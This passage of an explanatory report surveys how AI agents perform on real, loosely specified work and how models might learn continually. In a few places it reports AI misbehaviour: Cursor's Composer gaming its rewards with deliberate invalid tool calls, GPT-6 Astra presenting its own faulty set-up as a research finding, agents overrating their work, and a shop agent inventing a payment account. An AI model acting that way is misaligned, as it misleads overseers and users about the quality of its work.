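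OpenAI's follow-up on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined where its coding agents still performed unevenly. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. A single time horizon for "research" would not show these differences between tasks.

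Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the companies' figures to dispute forecasts based on METR's chart. For matching models at 80% success, those forecasts imply horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times longer than Google found. For the best model as of 1 September, the forecast horizon is 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

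The 26.7-hour figure is an estimate based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and not a METR measurement. Forecasters convert a model's score into the horizon they would expect METR to find. The result looks high. Going from 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 to 26.7 hours by September would require the 80% horizon to double about every month and a half, much faster than any doubling time METR has published. An error in the conversion may therefore explain part of Naam's gap.

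A gap remains even without the conversion. Opus 4.6 is presumably weaker than the models OpenAI was using internally in the autumn, yet its reported 80% horizon of 70 minutes is about six times OpenAI's 12 minutes. If the 46% and the 12 minutes describe the same work, a curve through both puts OpenAI's 50% horizon at roughly two hours, compared with 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The measured gap is therefore closer to sixfold than 133-fold at both success rates.

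The two kinds of horizon measure different things, so there is good reason to expect some gap between them. An agent compared with an OpenAI researcher is at a large disadvantage, because the researcher already knows the company's code. A job that takes the researcher 12 minutes might take one of METR's freelancers an hour or more. Real work also seldom comes with a program that can score it, and code can pass its tests but still be unacceptable to colleagues. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

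Naam also lists impossible tasks among critics' objections. A researcher may ask an agent for something that can't be done, whereas METR removes faulty tasks when it finds them. Even a modest share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten the 80% horizon, which makes it a fragile basis for comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of a company's tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On the curve for Opus 4.6, that would cut the 80% horizon from 70 minutes to about 7 minutes, while the 50% horizon would only fall from 12 hours to between 6 and 7 hours.

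The internal figures are still just as relevant to employers. An agent that fails because it lacks context or because nobody defined the task properly has still failed, and most jobs resemble those conditions more than they resemble METR's tests. METR similarly warns that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) also gives a cautious assessment of the company's model, finding that Google is automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but that there is no significant acceleration of the whole process. Anthropic has not published comparable data on its own tasks, though METR has studied the speed of research there.

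Naam's claim about growth may matter more than the ratios. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts predicted. Differences in context or scoring could shorten every internal horizon by the same factor without slowing growth, but a change in the tasks could slow it. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If October's one-hour tasks were harder for an agent than June's, the horizon would grow slowly even while the agents improved quickly. Giving the June and October models the same tasks would distinguish slower improvement from harder tasks.

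## How well do AI agents do real, loosely specified work?

Part of the gap between METR's tests and OpenAI's own work probably comes from what people leave out when they assign a task. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work from a company that sells AI training data, includes an example. A client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An AI agent correctly answered that she could exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax on either date, but it didn't mention the deadline for the exclusion. Owners usually must have lived in a home for at least two of the five years before they sell it, and Anna would stop meeting that condition around the end of August 2027. If the sale fell through and she needed a year to find another buyer, she could lose the whole exclusion.

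Anna didn't ask about the deadline because she didn't know it existed. A good accountant would have warned her anyway.

### Checkable and loosely specified work

A task is checkable if a program can decide whether the result is right, for instance by running tests on code. Work is loosely specified when the person assigning it leaves part of the goal, the standard or the background unstated. Most jobs include both kinds of work. For example, a program can check that a trip to Lisbon lasts three days and costs less than 600 euros, but not whether the hotel suits a traveller who didn't mention that they sleep badly.

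A vague request can be easy to fulfil. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to make "the most impressive thing I can share" with his readers, with almost no other guidance. Its first attempt was a video that Mollick considered about as good as a human expert's. Many different videos would have satisfied that request, whereas a good answer to Anna's much more precise question depended on one fact that she hadn't asked for.

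Reinforcement learning favours checkable work because it needs a score for every attempt. In one common version, a model attempts the same problem several times, and the training procedure compares each attempt's reward r with the group's average r̄. The difference

r − r̄

determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. Suppose a model writes a program 16 times and four versions pass the tests. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, the average is 0.25, so each passing version gets +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. Running the tests may take seconds, so developers can afford to do this millions of times.

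Suppose the model writes 16 plans for a research project. If the judge can't tell good plans from bad ones and gives them all the same score, the model has no differences to learn from. If the judge prefers bad plans, the model learns to write more of them. Developers could wait to see which plans succeed, but that might take years. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is too ill-defined or too slow to confirm for this kind of training.

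The pattern of recent progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, found faster improvement on three measures that mostly concern programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Similarly, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2, another recent Anthropic model, a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, based mainly on a test of speeding up the training of a small language model and on information from Anthropic. But METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, though it was not certain.

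### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, developed it with Scale Labs, part of a company that supplies AI training data. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or an average of $600 each.

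An agent receives the client's brief and files. In one project, the client wants a new 3D model of an engagement ring, with the emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. Other projects involve making a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, or a floor plan based on a scanned drawing, photographs and measurements. People then compare the agent's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good, with no partial credit for work that falls just short.

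The best agent succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%) in October 2025. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder and the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the July figure probably understates what the best agents can do now.

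The increase came partly from better models and partly from the testers' improvements to the set-up. The newer agents could operate more than 30 professional programs on a full desktop and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent acted as a demanding client, checking the work against the brief and sending it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found this useful because the first agent tended to overrate its own work.

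The computing budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. If Fable 5 spent its full budget every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950 ($150 / 0.158), compared with an average of $600 for a freelancer. The client would also have to pay someone to identify which projects were acceptable.

Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. Anyone who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was a rough, untextured set of shapes.

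The testers also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. They adjusted the agent until its verdicts on earlier models matched the human verdicts overall, then used it to judge two new models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it accepted far too many projects from the new ones. It accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 15, so people rejected at least 28 of those 43. If developers had used this judge to train the model, at least 65% of the projects it rewarded as acceptable would have been unacceptable. Checking such projects properly requires opening the files in the right programs and inspecting them, which agents still do poorly.

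METR's measure of task length, the time a task takes a person, is a poor predictor of whether agents can complete these projects. Success rates didn't fall as the projects got longer for people, and if anything they rose slightly. Agents could finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music or testing a game that runs in real time.

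The projects are still more clearly defined than many jobs, because each one comes with a written brief and a finished example for judges to compare with the agent's work. The agent doesn't have to work out which project the client needs.

### Can AI do the work of Epoch's staff?

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own employees' work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how researcher Anson Ho began in February with three tasks. He was dissatisfied with tests such as OpenAI's GDPval, which covers work from many occupations. GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on it, but AI's effects on the economy still seemed small.

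Ho asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over 40 settings. The new site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. He then had Claude Opus 4.5 write an article from a set of survey results. The article left out some of the questions and made unsupported claims about the forecasters. Ho gave the model about 40 comments over two rounds. Its revisions fixed some problems but introduced others, and he decided it would be easier to start again.

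The third task, moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, takes Ho about two hours and requires little thought. Claude's browser extension had trouble copying the text. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored the work against a list of requirements based on what Epoch expects of its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

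The 65% score isn't directly comparable to the 16% on the Remote Labor Index because the rubric gives partial credit. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. The missing 35% may also include the hardest parts of the work. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

One mistake by GPT-6 Astra shows why someone has to check the output carefully. In a small experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first. A program that only checked whether the experiment had run and produced a report would have accepted the work.

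In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and had to design a new one. It crowded too much information into the chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a pattern from examples or making judgments.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a newer round in November, in which Epoch again tested six models. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which rank highest on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the employee standard.

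That result partly reflects how Epoch chooses the tasks. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once a model can do them, models will keep failing the remaining ones no matter how much of the original work they have taken over, so the history of removed tasks is as informative as the latest scores.

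For now, these models are more useful to Epoch as assistants than as replacements for employees. An employee can start from a draft that meets two thirds of the requirements, but has to find out which requirements it doesn't meet.

### METR's judgment tasks

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR includes tasks that depend on judgment and matter for automating AI research. In one, a model has to design a new test of AI systems. A good test has to measure the intended ability, be neither too easy nor too hard, and resist shortcuts. METR's researchers score the design, since a program can check that the test runs but can't judge whether it is useful.

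METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The same article reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. It doesn't explain how the two results fit together, but they could both be true if the bar measures whether a design is competent rather than whether METR's researchers can use it.

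In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This result is harder to interpret than a failed program, because philosophers disagree about which arguments are good. A model could do badly because it misses obvious flaws, or because it applies defensible standards that differ from those of the people who set the scores.

Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish. METR can use the same program to check code for years, but it needs skilled people to judge each new design, and they may not always apply the same standard. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to change work gradually, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

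### Running a shop

Running a business involves many small, mostly easy tasks and decisions whose results appear weeks later. An AI-run shop in San Francisco reportedly lost about $62,000 in four months. The loss alone is weak evidence against the agent, and the agent's mistakes are more informative. A new shop pays for rent, fittings and its first stock before it has regular customers, so a person might have lost as much in the same building.

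A smaller and older trial shows what such mistakes look like. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The business started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. By Anthropic's account, the agent's errors included these:

- A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs about $15 online. The agent replied that it would keep the request in mind.
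- It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.
- It gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discounts, then resumed them within days.
- It told customers to send payments to an account that it had made up.

None of these losses was a normal cost of opening a shop. Ignoring the $100 offer and selling the cubes at a loss were errors of judgment, though the agent might have avoided the loss on the cubes if its records had shown the cost next to the price. Resuming the discounts looks like a failure of memory, or at least a failure to stick to a decision. The agent also invented an account instead of using the payment tool it had.

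Anthropic continued the trial later in 2025 with newer models and better tools, including records of customers and costs. It also made the agent follow fixed procedures, such as looking up prices and delivery times before making an offer. The better records solved much of the pricing problem, and the shop largely stopped losing money. But they did little to help the agent resist customers who argued with it. When reporters at The Wall Street Journal tried a version in their newsroom, they persuaded it to give its stock away, and it lost more than $1,000.

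### Simulated companies

Simulations let researchers test many models on the same working day. ORGWorld has 56 simulated companies, each with nine workplace systems, a 29-document handbook and 15 artificial colleagues. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), an agent works a nine-hour day in which it answers routine requests, helps with projects across several departments and deals with new events. It passes only if it completes every duty and does nothing the rules prohibit.

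Claude Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%.

As with the steps of a long task, small differences in reliability on each duty become large differences over a whole day. If a day had 20 duties and an agent had a 98% chance of succeeding at each, it would pass about 67% of days (0.98²⁰). At 92% per duty, it would pass about 19%. The weaker models may therefore do most of each day's work correctly, but an employer would still notice the errors, because one forbidden payment can matter more than 19 correctly answered emails.

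AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, has over 600 tasks in simulated companies. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the benchmark scores only the data an agent leaves behind, so an agent gets no credit for reporting that it has updated an employee's record if the record hasn't changed. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score on human-resources tasks, 43.3%.

| Test | Who or what judges? | What counts as success? | Best result |
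|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | People | Whole project at least as good as a professional's | 15.8% |
| Epoch's staff tasks, October 2026 | A rubric based on Epoch's standards for employees | Share of requirements met | 65% |
| ORGWorld, December 2026 | Software | Every duty done and no rule broken | 69.6% of days |
| AutomationBench, human resources | Software | Correct data at the end | 43.3% |

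A program can grade the last two tests because their designers know the right outcome. These tests measure whether an agent can find instructions spread over many documents and messages. They measure less reliably whether it has good taste or notices a problem that nobody wrote down.

### Missing context and poor harnesses

Optimists about agents reply that many of these failures come from missing information or a bad set-up and are disappearing quickly. There is good evidence for this. Ho thought Claude's article suffered partly because Claude knew too little about his preferences as a writer. The office shop improved once the agent had proper records, and results on freelance projects improved when a second agent checked the work. A human employee would also make mistakes if they had to work from one written request, without knowing the company or being able to ask a question.

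Some test designers also make their tasks harder on purpose. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* notes that the makers of APEX-Agents, a test based on investment banking, consulting and law, used language models to help make its tasks harder. It is unclear how much this made the tasks differ from normal work in those fields.

But missing context doesn't explain every failure. Fable 5.1 made the cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style. GPT-6 Astra had chosen the token limit that ruined its experiment, so it had the information it needed to find the fault. Many jobs also involve finding out what information is missing. Anna went to a tax adviser because she didn't know the rules, so she couldn't have put the 2027 deadline in her request.

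The claim about speed is stronger. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in about eight months, though a better harness may account for some of the increase. In February, Ho thought an AI had an even chance of rebuilding the website to his standard on the first try by late 2027, moving the article by mid-2028, and writing an article he liked, after two rounds of comments, by late 2028 or early 2029. He finds writing an article easier than rebuilding the website, but he gave it the latest date, partly because companies can't easily measure whether writing is getting better.

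## Can a model with fixed weights learn as it acts?

Anson Ho gave Claude about 40 comments on the article it wrote for Epoch AI. A junior colleague would have remembered some of them and needed fewer on the next article. The comments didn't change Claude's weights, so its next article for Ho will probably have the same faults unless somebody saves the comments and shows them to Claude again.

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after training, without losing earlier skills. An agent that ran a travel business for a year would need it. Researchers disagree about whether this requires changing the weights or a model with fixed weights can learn enough from text that it rereads.

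### Workers improve, models start afresh

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was the main reason companies couldn't use language models as employees. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and rated their work 5 out of 10. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked, but he could only try to improve a model's work by rewriting its instructions.

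Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt and leaves, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. No student learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes get.

The analogy is somewhat unfair to models, because the next student is a beginner, while the next session uses the same network, which already writes competently and lacks only the particular lesson. The model is more like an expert player with amnesia, who could do a lot with a page of notes about tonight's concert. But the analogy works well for skills that people can't put into words, which may include an editor's sense of which clip will be popular.

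Ryan Greenblatt, replying below the post, thought the gap was one of degree. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning can also do, though current systems are worse at judging their own work and need more examples. He also thought something other than learning on the job holds models back on most useful tasks. GPT-6 Astra's faulty token limit at Epoch is one example of such an obstacle.

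In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human text is running out as a source of improvement and that future agents will learn mainly from data they generate by acting. AlphaProof, a mathematics program, started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn from continuous experience over years, with rewards that come from the world. A health assistant, for example, might learn over many months from a user's heart rate and sleep.

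AlphaProof shows how much a system can learn from experience, but it had a fast, reliable proof checker, and a travel business has no equivalent.

Khurram Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis" implies that developers can't train an agent on everything in advance. As *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains the hypothesis, the world is orders of magnitude larger than any agent, so it always seems to the agent to be changing. No fixed model could hold all of it, and the agent has to keep updating the part it needs.

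### Three places to keep a lesson

Suppose a travel company's assistant books a Lisbon hotel on Monday for a customer who lands at 1 a.m. The front desk closes at midnight, and the manager corrects the booking. On Friday, another customer, who lands in Porto at 11:30 p.m., wants to collect a hire car from a desk that closes at 11. If the assistant has learned Monday's lesson in a general form, it will check the rental desk's hours.

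| Where the lesson is | What it contains | How long it lasts | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The full exchange | Until the conversation ends or the window fills | The model has to take the text into account at every step | Accuracy falls as the text grows, or a summary omits the reason |
| Notes and files | Selected lessons, procedures or code | Until someone changes or deletes them | Writing, finding and reading the notes | The program misses the right note, or the note is out of date |
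| Weights | A changed tendency, spread over many numbers | Until later training alters it | Training and testing a new version | Training damages other skills |

If one conversation runs all week and still fits in the context window, the model can see Monday's exchange on Friday and may recognise that it applies to cars. If each customer gets a new conversation, the model no longer has Monday's exchange. Compaction, which replaces earlier exchanges with a summary, is a compromise, but the summary might record that the assistant changed the hotel and leave out why. Claude Code often reversed an improvement it had worked out with Patel because the summary didn't include the reason for it.

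Longer context windows help, but they require much more computation. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), Patel called it implausible that windows could grow from 2 million to a billion tokens without a new kind of architecture. A window 500 times as long needs about 250,000 times as many comparisons between tokens.

Notes last longer. On Monday evening, the harness could prompt the model to write down what it learned. "This hotel's desk closes at midnight" won't help the model arrange car hire in Porto on Friday, but "check that someone will be there when the customer arrives" will, if the harness finds it. A search for notes about car hire could easily miss one filed under hotels.

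Researchers have tried several kinds of notes. According to *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), Reflexion and ExpeL store written reflections, Voyager stores working programs, and Agent Workflow Memory stores recurring sequences of actions. The paper also introduces ReScopeBench, a test in which local changes make parts of an agent's experience out of date. For instance, the Lisbon hotel might have hired a night porter by Friday.

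Notes also have an advantage over human habits because an agent can read and edit them, as the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) points out. People can inspect them too. *Forage V2* (2026) describes agents that record lessons after each job in documents other agents can use. It passes these lessons from Anthropic's Opus model to its Sonnet model.

But more notes don't reliably make an agent better, as *Evolver* (2026) acknowledges about its own method. Results also varied by task in *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents with fixed weights. On a couple of tasks, Mistral Large went from no successes in four attempts to three in four with stored experience, but it still failed every attempt on several others.

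The company could instead train the model on Monday's corrected booking. On Friday, the assistant wouldn't need to find a note, because its behaviour would already have changed. But with just one example, the model might learn only to avoid that hotel.

Further training also invalidates some of a released model's earlier testing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes this as a bigger drawback than the computing time. The model's test results, security reviews and sometimes an outside approval apply only to one exact set of weights. If the weights change every night, the company has to decide how much of that work to repeat.

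### Why new training damages old skills

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a network trains on something new. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) cites work on it from as early as 1989 and more recent evidence that larger language models forget more.

Training a model on a new skill can erase an old one because different skills share weights. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, both equal to 5. The old skill works whenever a + b = 10, and the new skill needs a = 9. Training on the new skill raises a to 9 and leaves b at 5, so the sum becomes 14 and the old skill no longer works. Lowering b to 1 would have preserved both skills, but training only corrects errors on the examples it includes, and none of them involved the old skill.

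One remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old examples into the new training. This would lower b to 1 in the example above. But a company that downloads a model may not have the old examples, and rehearsing everything a large model can do would be expensive.

Sutton has founded a company called Oak Lab with Javed to build agents that learn continuously. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he considers forgetting "totally curable", based on the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop.

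A method that works with existing language models comes from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. It uses one model in two roles. The teacher sees a question x together with an expert's demonstration c, while the student sees only x. The student writes an answer y, and training reduces the difference

D(π(y | x) ‖ π(y | x, c)),

where π gives the model's probabilities and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In the travel example, the teacher would see the manager's correction, and training would continue until the student behaved as if it had seen it too. A lesson that started in the context window would end up in the weights.

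The student forgets less because it practises on its own answers, and because the teacher's answers are fairly close to what the student would have written. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a model with 7 billion weights got 42% right alone and 100% with a demonstration. Each demonstration was chosen to match the question, so the 100% isn't evidence of transfer. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the model almost twice as far from its original behaviour as adding a demonstration did (1.26 against 0.68).

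Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on three skills in a row. With self-distillation, it learned each skill and kept the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill dropped as soon as it started the next. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation: a hint changes the teacher's behaviour only at the step where the model went wrong, so training leaves the other steps mostly unchanged.

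### Updating weights during use

Fallah and colleagues tested a system that trains while people use it. It stores an agent's recent attempts with their rewards, trains a small set of added weights in the background, and loads the updated weights without stopping the service. Each attempt stays in storage for a while, so the system can learn from it several times.

The agent, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, had to keep following a set of complicated rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker changed its approach as the agent improved. The task had 100 scenarios in five groups.

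| Method | Success on later, unseen groups | Loss on earlier groups | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Examples in the context window | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| Weight updates with PPO, a common method | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| Weight updates with self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

Updating the weights worked much better here than putting examples in the context window. But the agent did slightly worse with the examples than with no learning, so this was a weak version of learning from text. A larger model with carefully edited notes might have done much better.

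Other researchers want to change the architecture. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person with amnesia, as Barandiaran and Almendros do. It traces the problem to the model's parts updating at only two speeds. Attention, which compares the tokens in the context window, responds to every new token, while the layers that hold long-term knowledge never change after training.

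Their design, Hope, adds update speeds in between. Some layers update often, so they adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they stored. Others update rarely and keep information longer. If a fast layer loses something, the model may recover part of it from a slower one. In the travel example, a fast layer might hold Monday's correction for the rest of the day, while a slow one might change only after several similar corrections. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results on learning new languages and answering questions about new documents, but Hope is a proof of concept.

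A model can also edit its own weights directly. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November experiment by Jiajun Fan and colleagues. A model with 27 billion weights examined its graded answers to maths problems and found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished finished answers from those that had run out of tokens. Weakening that pattern made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 new problems. The improvement is lasting, but it seems to come more from correcting a bad habit than from learning new mathematics.

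### Does any product already do this?

The clearest case is the coding tool Cursor. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of its training, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

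0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to stay silent when p is below 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version and collect data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

By March 2026, Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company derives rewards from billions of tokens of user interactions, updates all the weights, tests the new version and releases it, as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

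Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both, but a company that updates a model several times a day needs people or programs that notice such problems quickly.

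Whether this counts as a frontier system depends on the standard. Cursor built a later version, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at their lower reasoning settings on an index of coding tests. That put it close to the best models of the time in coding.

The leading general models seem unable to learn as they act. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote that most other companies released a new named model every few months. In January 2026, Shenfeld and colleagues still described AI systems as static after deployment. Elon Musk promised that February that Grok 4.2 would improve every week from use, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), but a weekly release could also come from ordinary retraining.

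Cursor's system wouldn't solve Patel's problem either, because it learns from all its users together. A correction one manager makes on Monday would have almost no effect on the version they use on Friday. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would come closer to what Patel wants.

### Are long contexts and good notes enough?

Many optimists think a model can learn without weight updates. Silver and Sutton's definition of learning from experience is compatible with this view, since a footnote in it includes adaptation in context as well as changes to the weights. GPT-6 Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3 is also good evidence for the view, because the model worked out unfamiliar games with fixed weights and a record of its own reasoning. But each game was short, and Astra didn't have to remember it months later.

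The broadest comparison so far is *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which tested eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B. Two change only the text the model sees. GEPA rewrites the instructions, and ACE keeps a file of advice. The other six change the weights or add compressed information to the model.

Learning stored as text improved results quickly, but the gains faded quickly when the model moved to an unrelated subject. GEPA, which rewrites the model's prompt, raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain once it started on biology. Only a version of self-distillation finished with all three subjects at or above their starting scores.

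The ranking of methods changed when the task was to learn new facts from monthly copies of Wikipedia. GEPA did best on facts that had changed, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Self-distillation did worse, with its score on unchanged facts falling from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, updated facts with the least damage to unchanged ones, but it did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where the rewards were mostly noise.

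These results suggest that notes aren't always enough and that changing the weights isn't always better. The model was small and wasn't using its reasoning mode, so a leading model might make much better use of the same notes.

A note is probably the best way to store a fact such as who the hotel's new night porter is, because someone can change one line without affecting anything else. Training the weights seems more promising for an editor's judgment, which a long list of written preferences may never capture. An agent could also use both, keeping Monday's correction as a note and training on the week's notes at the weekend, after someone has removed the bad ones.

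AI companies train many specific skills into their models in advance. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) says he thinks this would make little sense if they were close to building something that learns like a person. That is suggestive, but even if each copy of a model could learn a skill on the job, training the skill once and giving it to millions of users may be cheaper.

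### Does a lesson carry over to the next task?

If an assistant is corrected about a hotel on Monday, applying the lesson by checking the car desk on Friday is more useful than remembering the hotel. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measures this effect on later tasks as forward transfer. For each new task, it takes the model's score just before training on that task, subtracts the original model's score, and averages the differences. If the original assistant handles 30% of late car pick-ups correctly, and the assistant corrected about hotels handles 45%, the forward transfer to that task is 15 points.

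There is decent evidence of transfer between similar tasks. In Fallah and colleagues' test, weight updates with self-distillation brought success on unseen scenarios to 61.2%, although all the scenarios were of the same general kind. Notes can transfer too. ACE's file of advice raised the success rate of a model with 32 billion weights from 32.4% to 46.5% on chains of three dependent actions in an email program. Success was close to zero on chains of ten actions, with or without the file.

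The evidence for transfer to less similar tasks is weaker. In the share-price test, the model trained by self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years but stayed around 50% on the years it had trained on, so the later years may have been easier to predict.

An experiment to settle the matter would give the same leading model the same job for six months in several versions. One version would start afresh each day, another would keep notes, a third would update its weights, and a fourth would do both. The versions would get the same feedback and computing budget, and newly hired people would do the job alongside them. Every week, the researchers would set three kinds of test:

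- related tasks that share a principle with past corrections but not their wording, such as the car desk after the hotel
- tasks where an old lesson no longer holds, as in ReScopeBench
- unrelated tasks from before the job began, to detect forgetting

They would also need to check where each lesson is stored. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) does this by training 20 facts into a model one at a time, then asking questions without supplying the facts, so any correct answer has to come from the weights. For comparison, the original model gets the relevant fact in its prompt.

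If the version with notes kept improving on related tasks as fast as the new employees, Patel would be wrong that a new kind of learning is needed. If it levelled off after a few weeks while the versions with changing weights kept improving, fixed weights would be the likely obstacle. If only the employees kept improving, current methods of updating weights wouldn't be enough either.

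## Why do researchers disagree about how far AI is from AGI?

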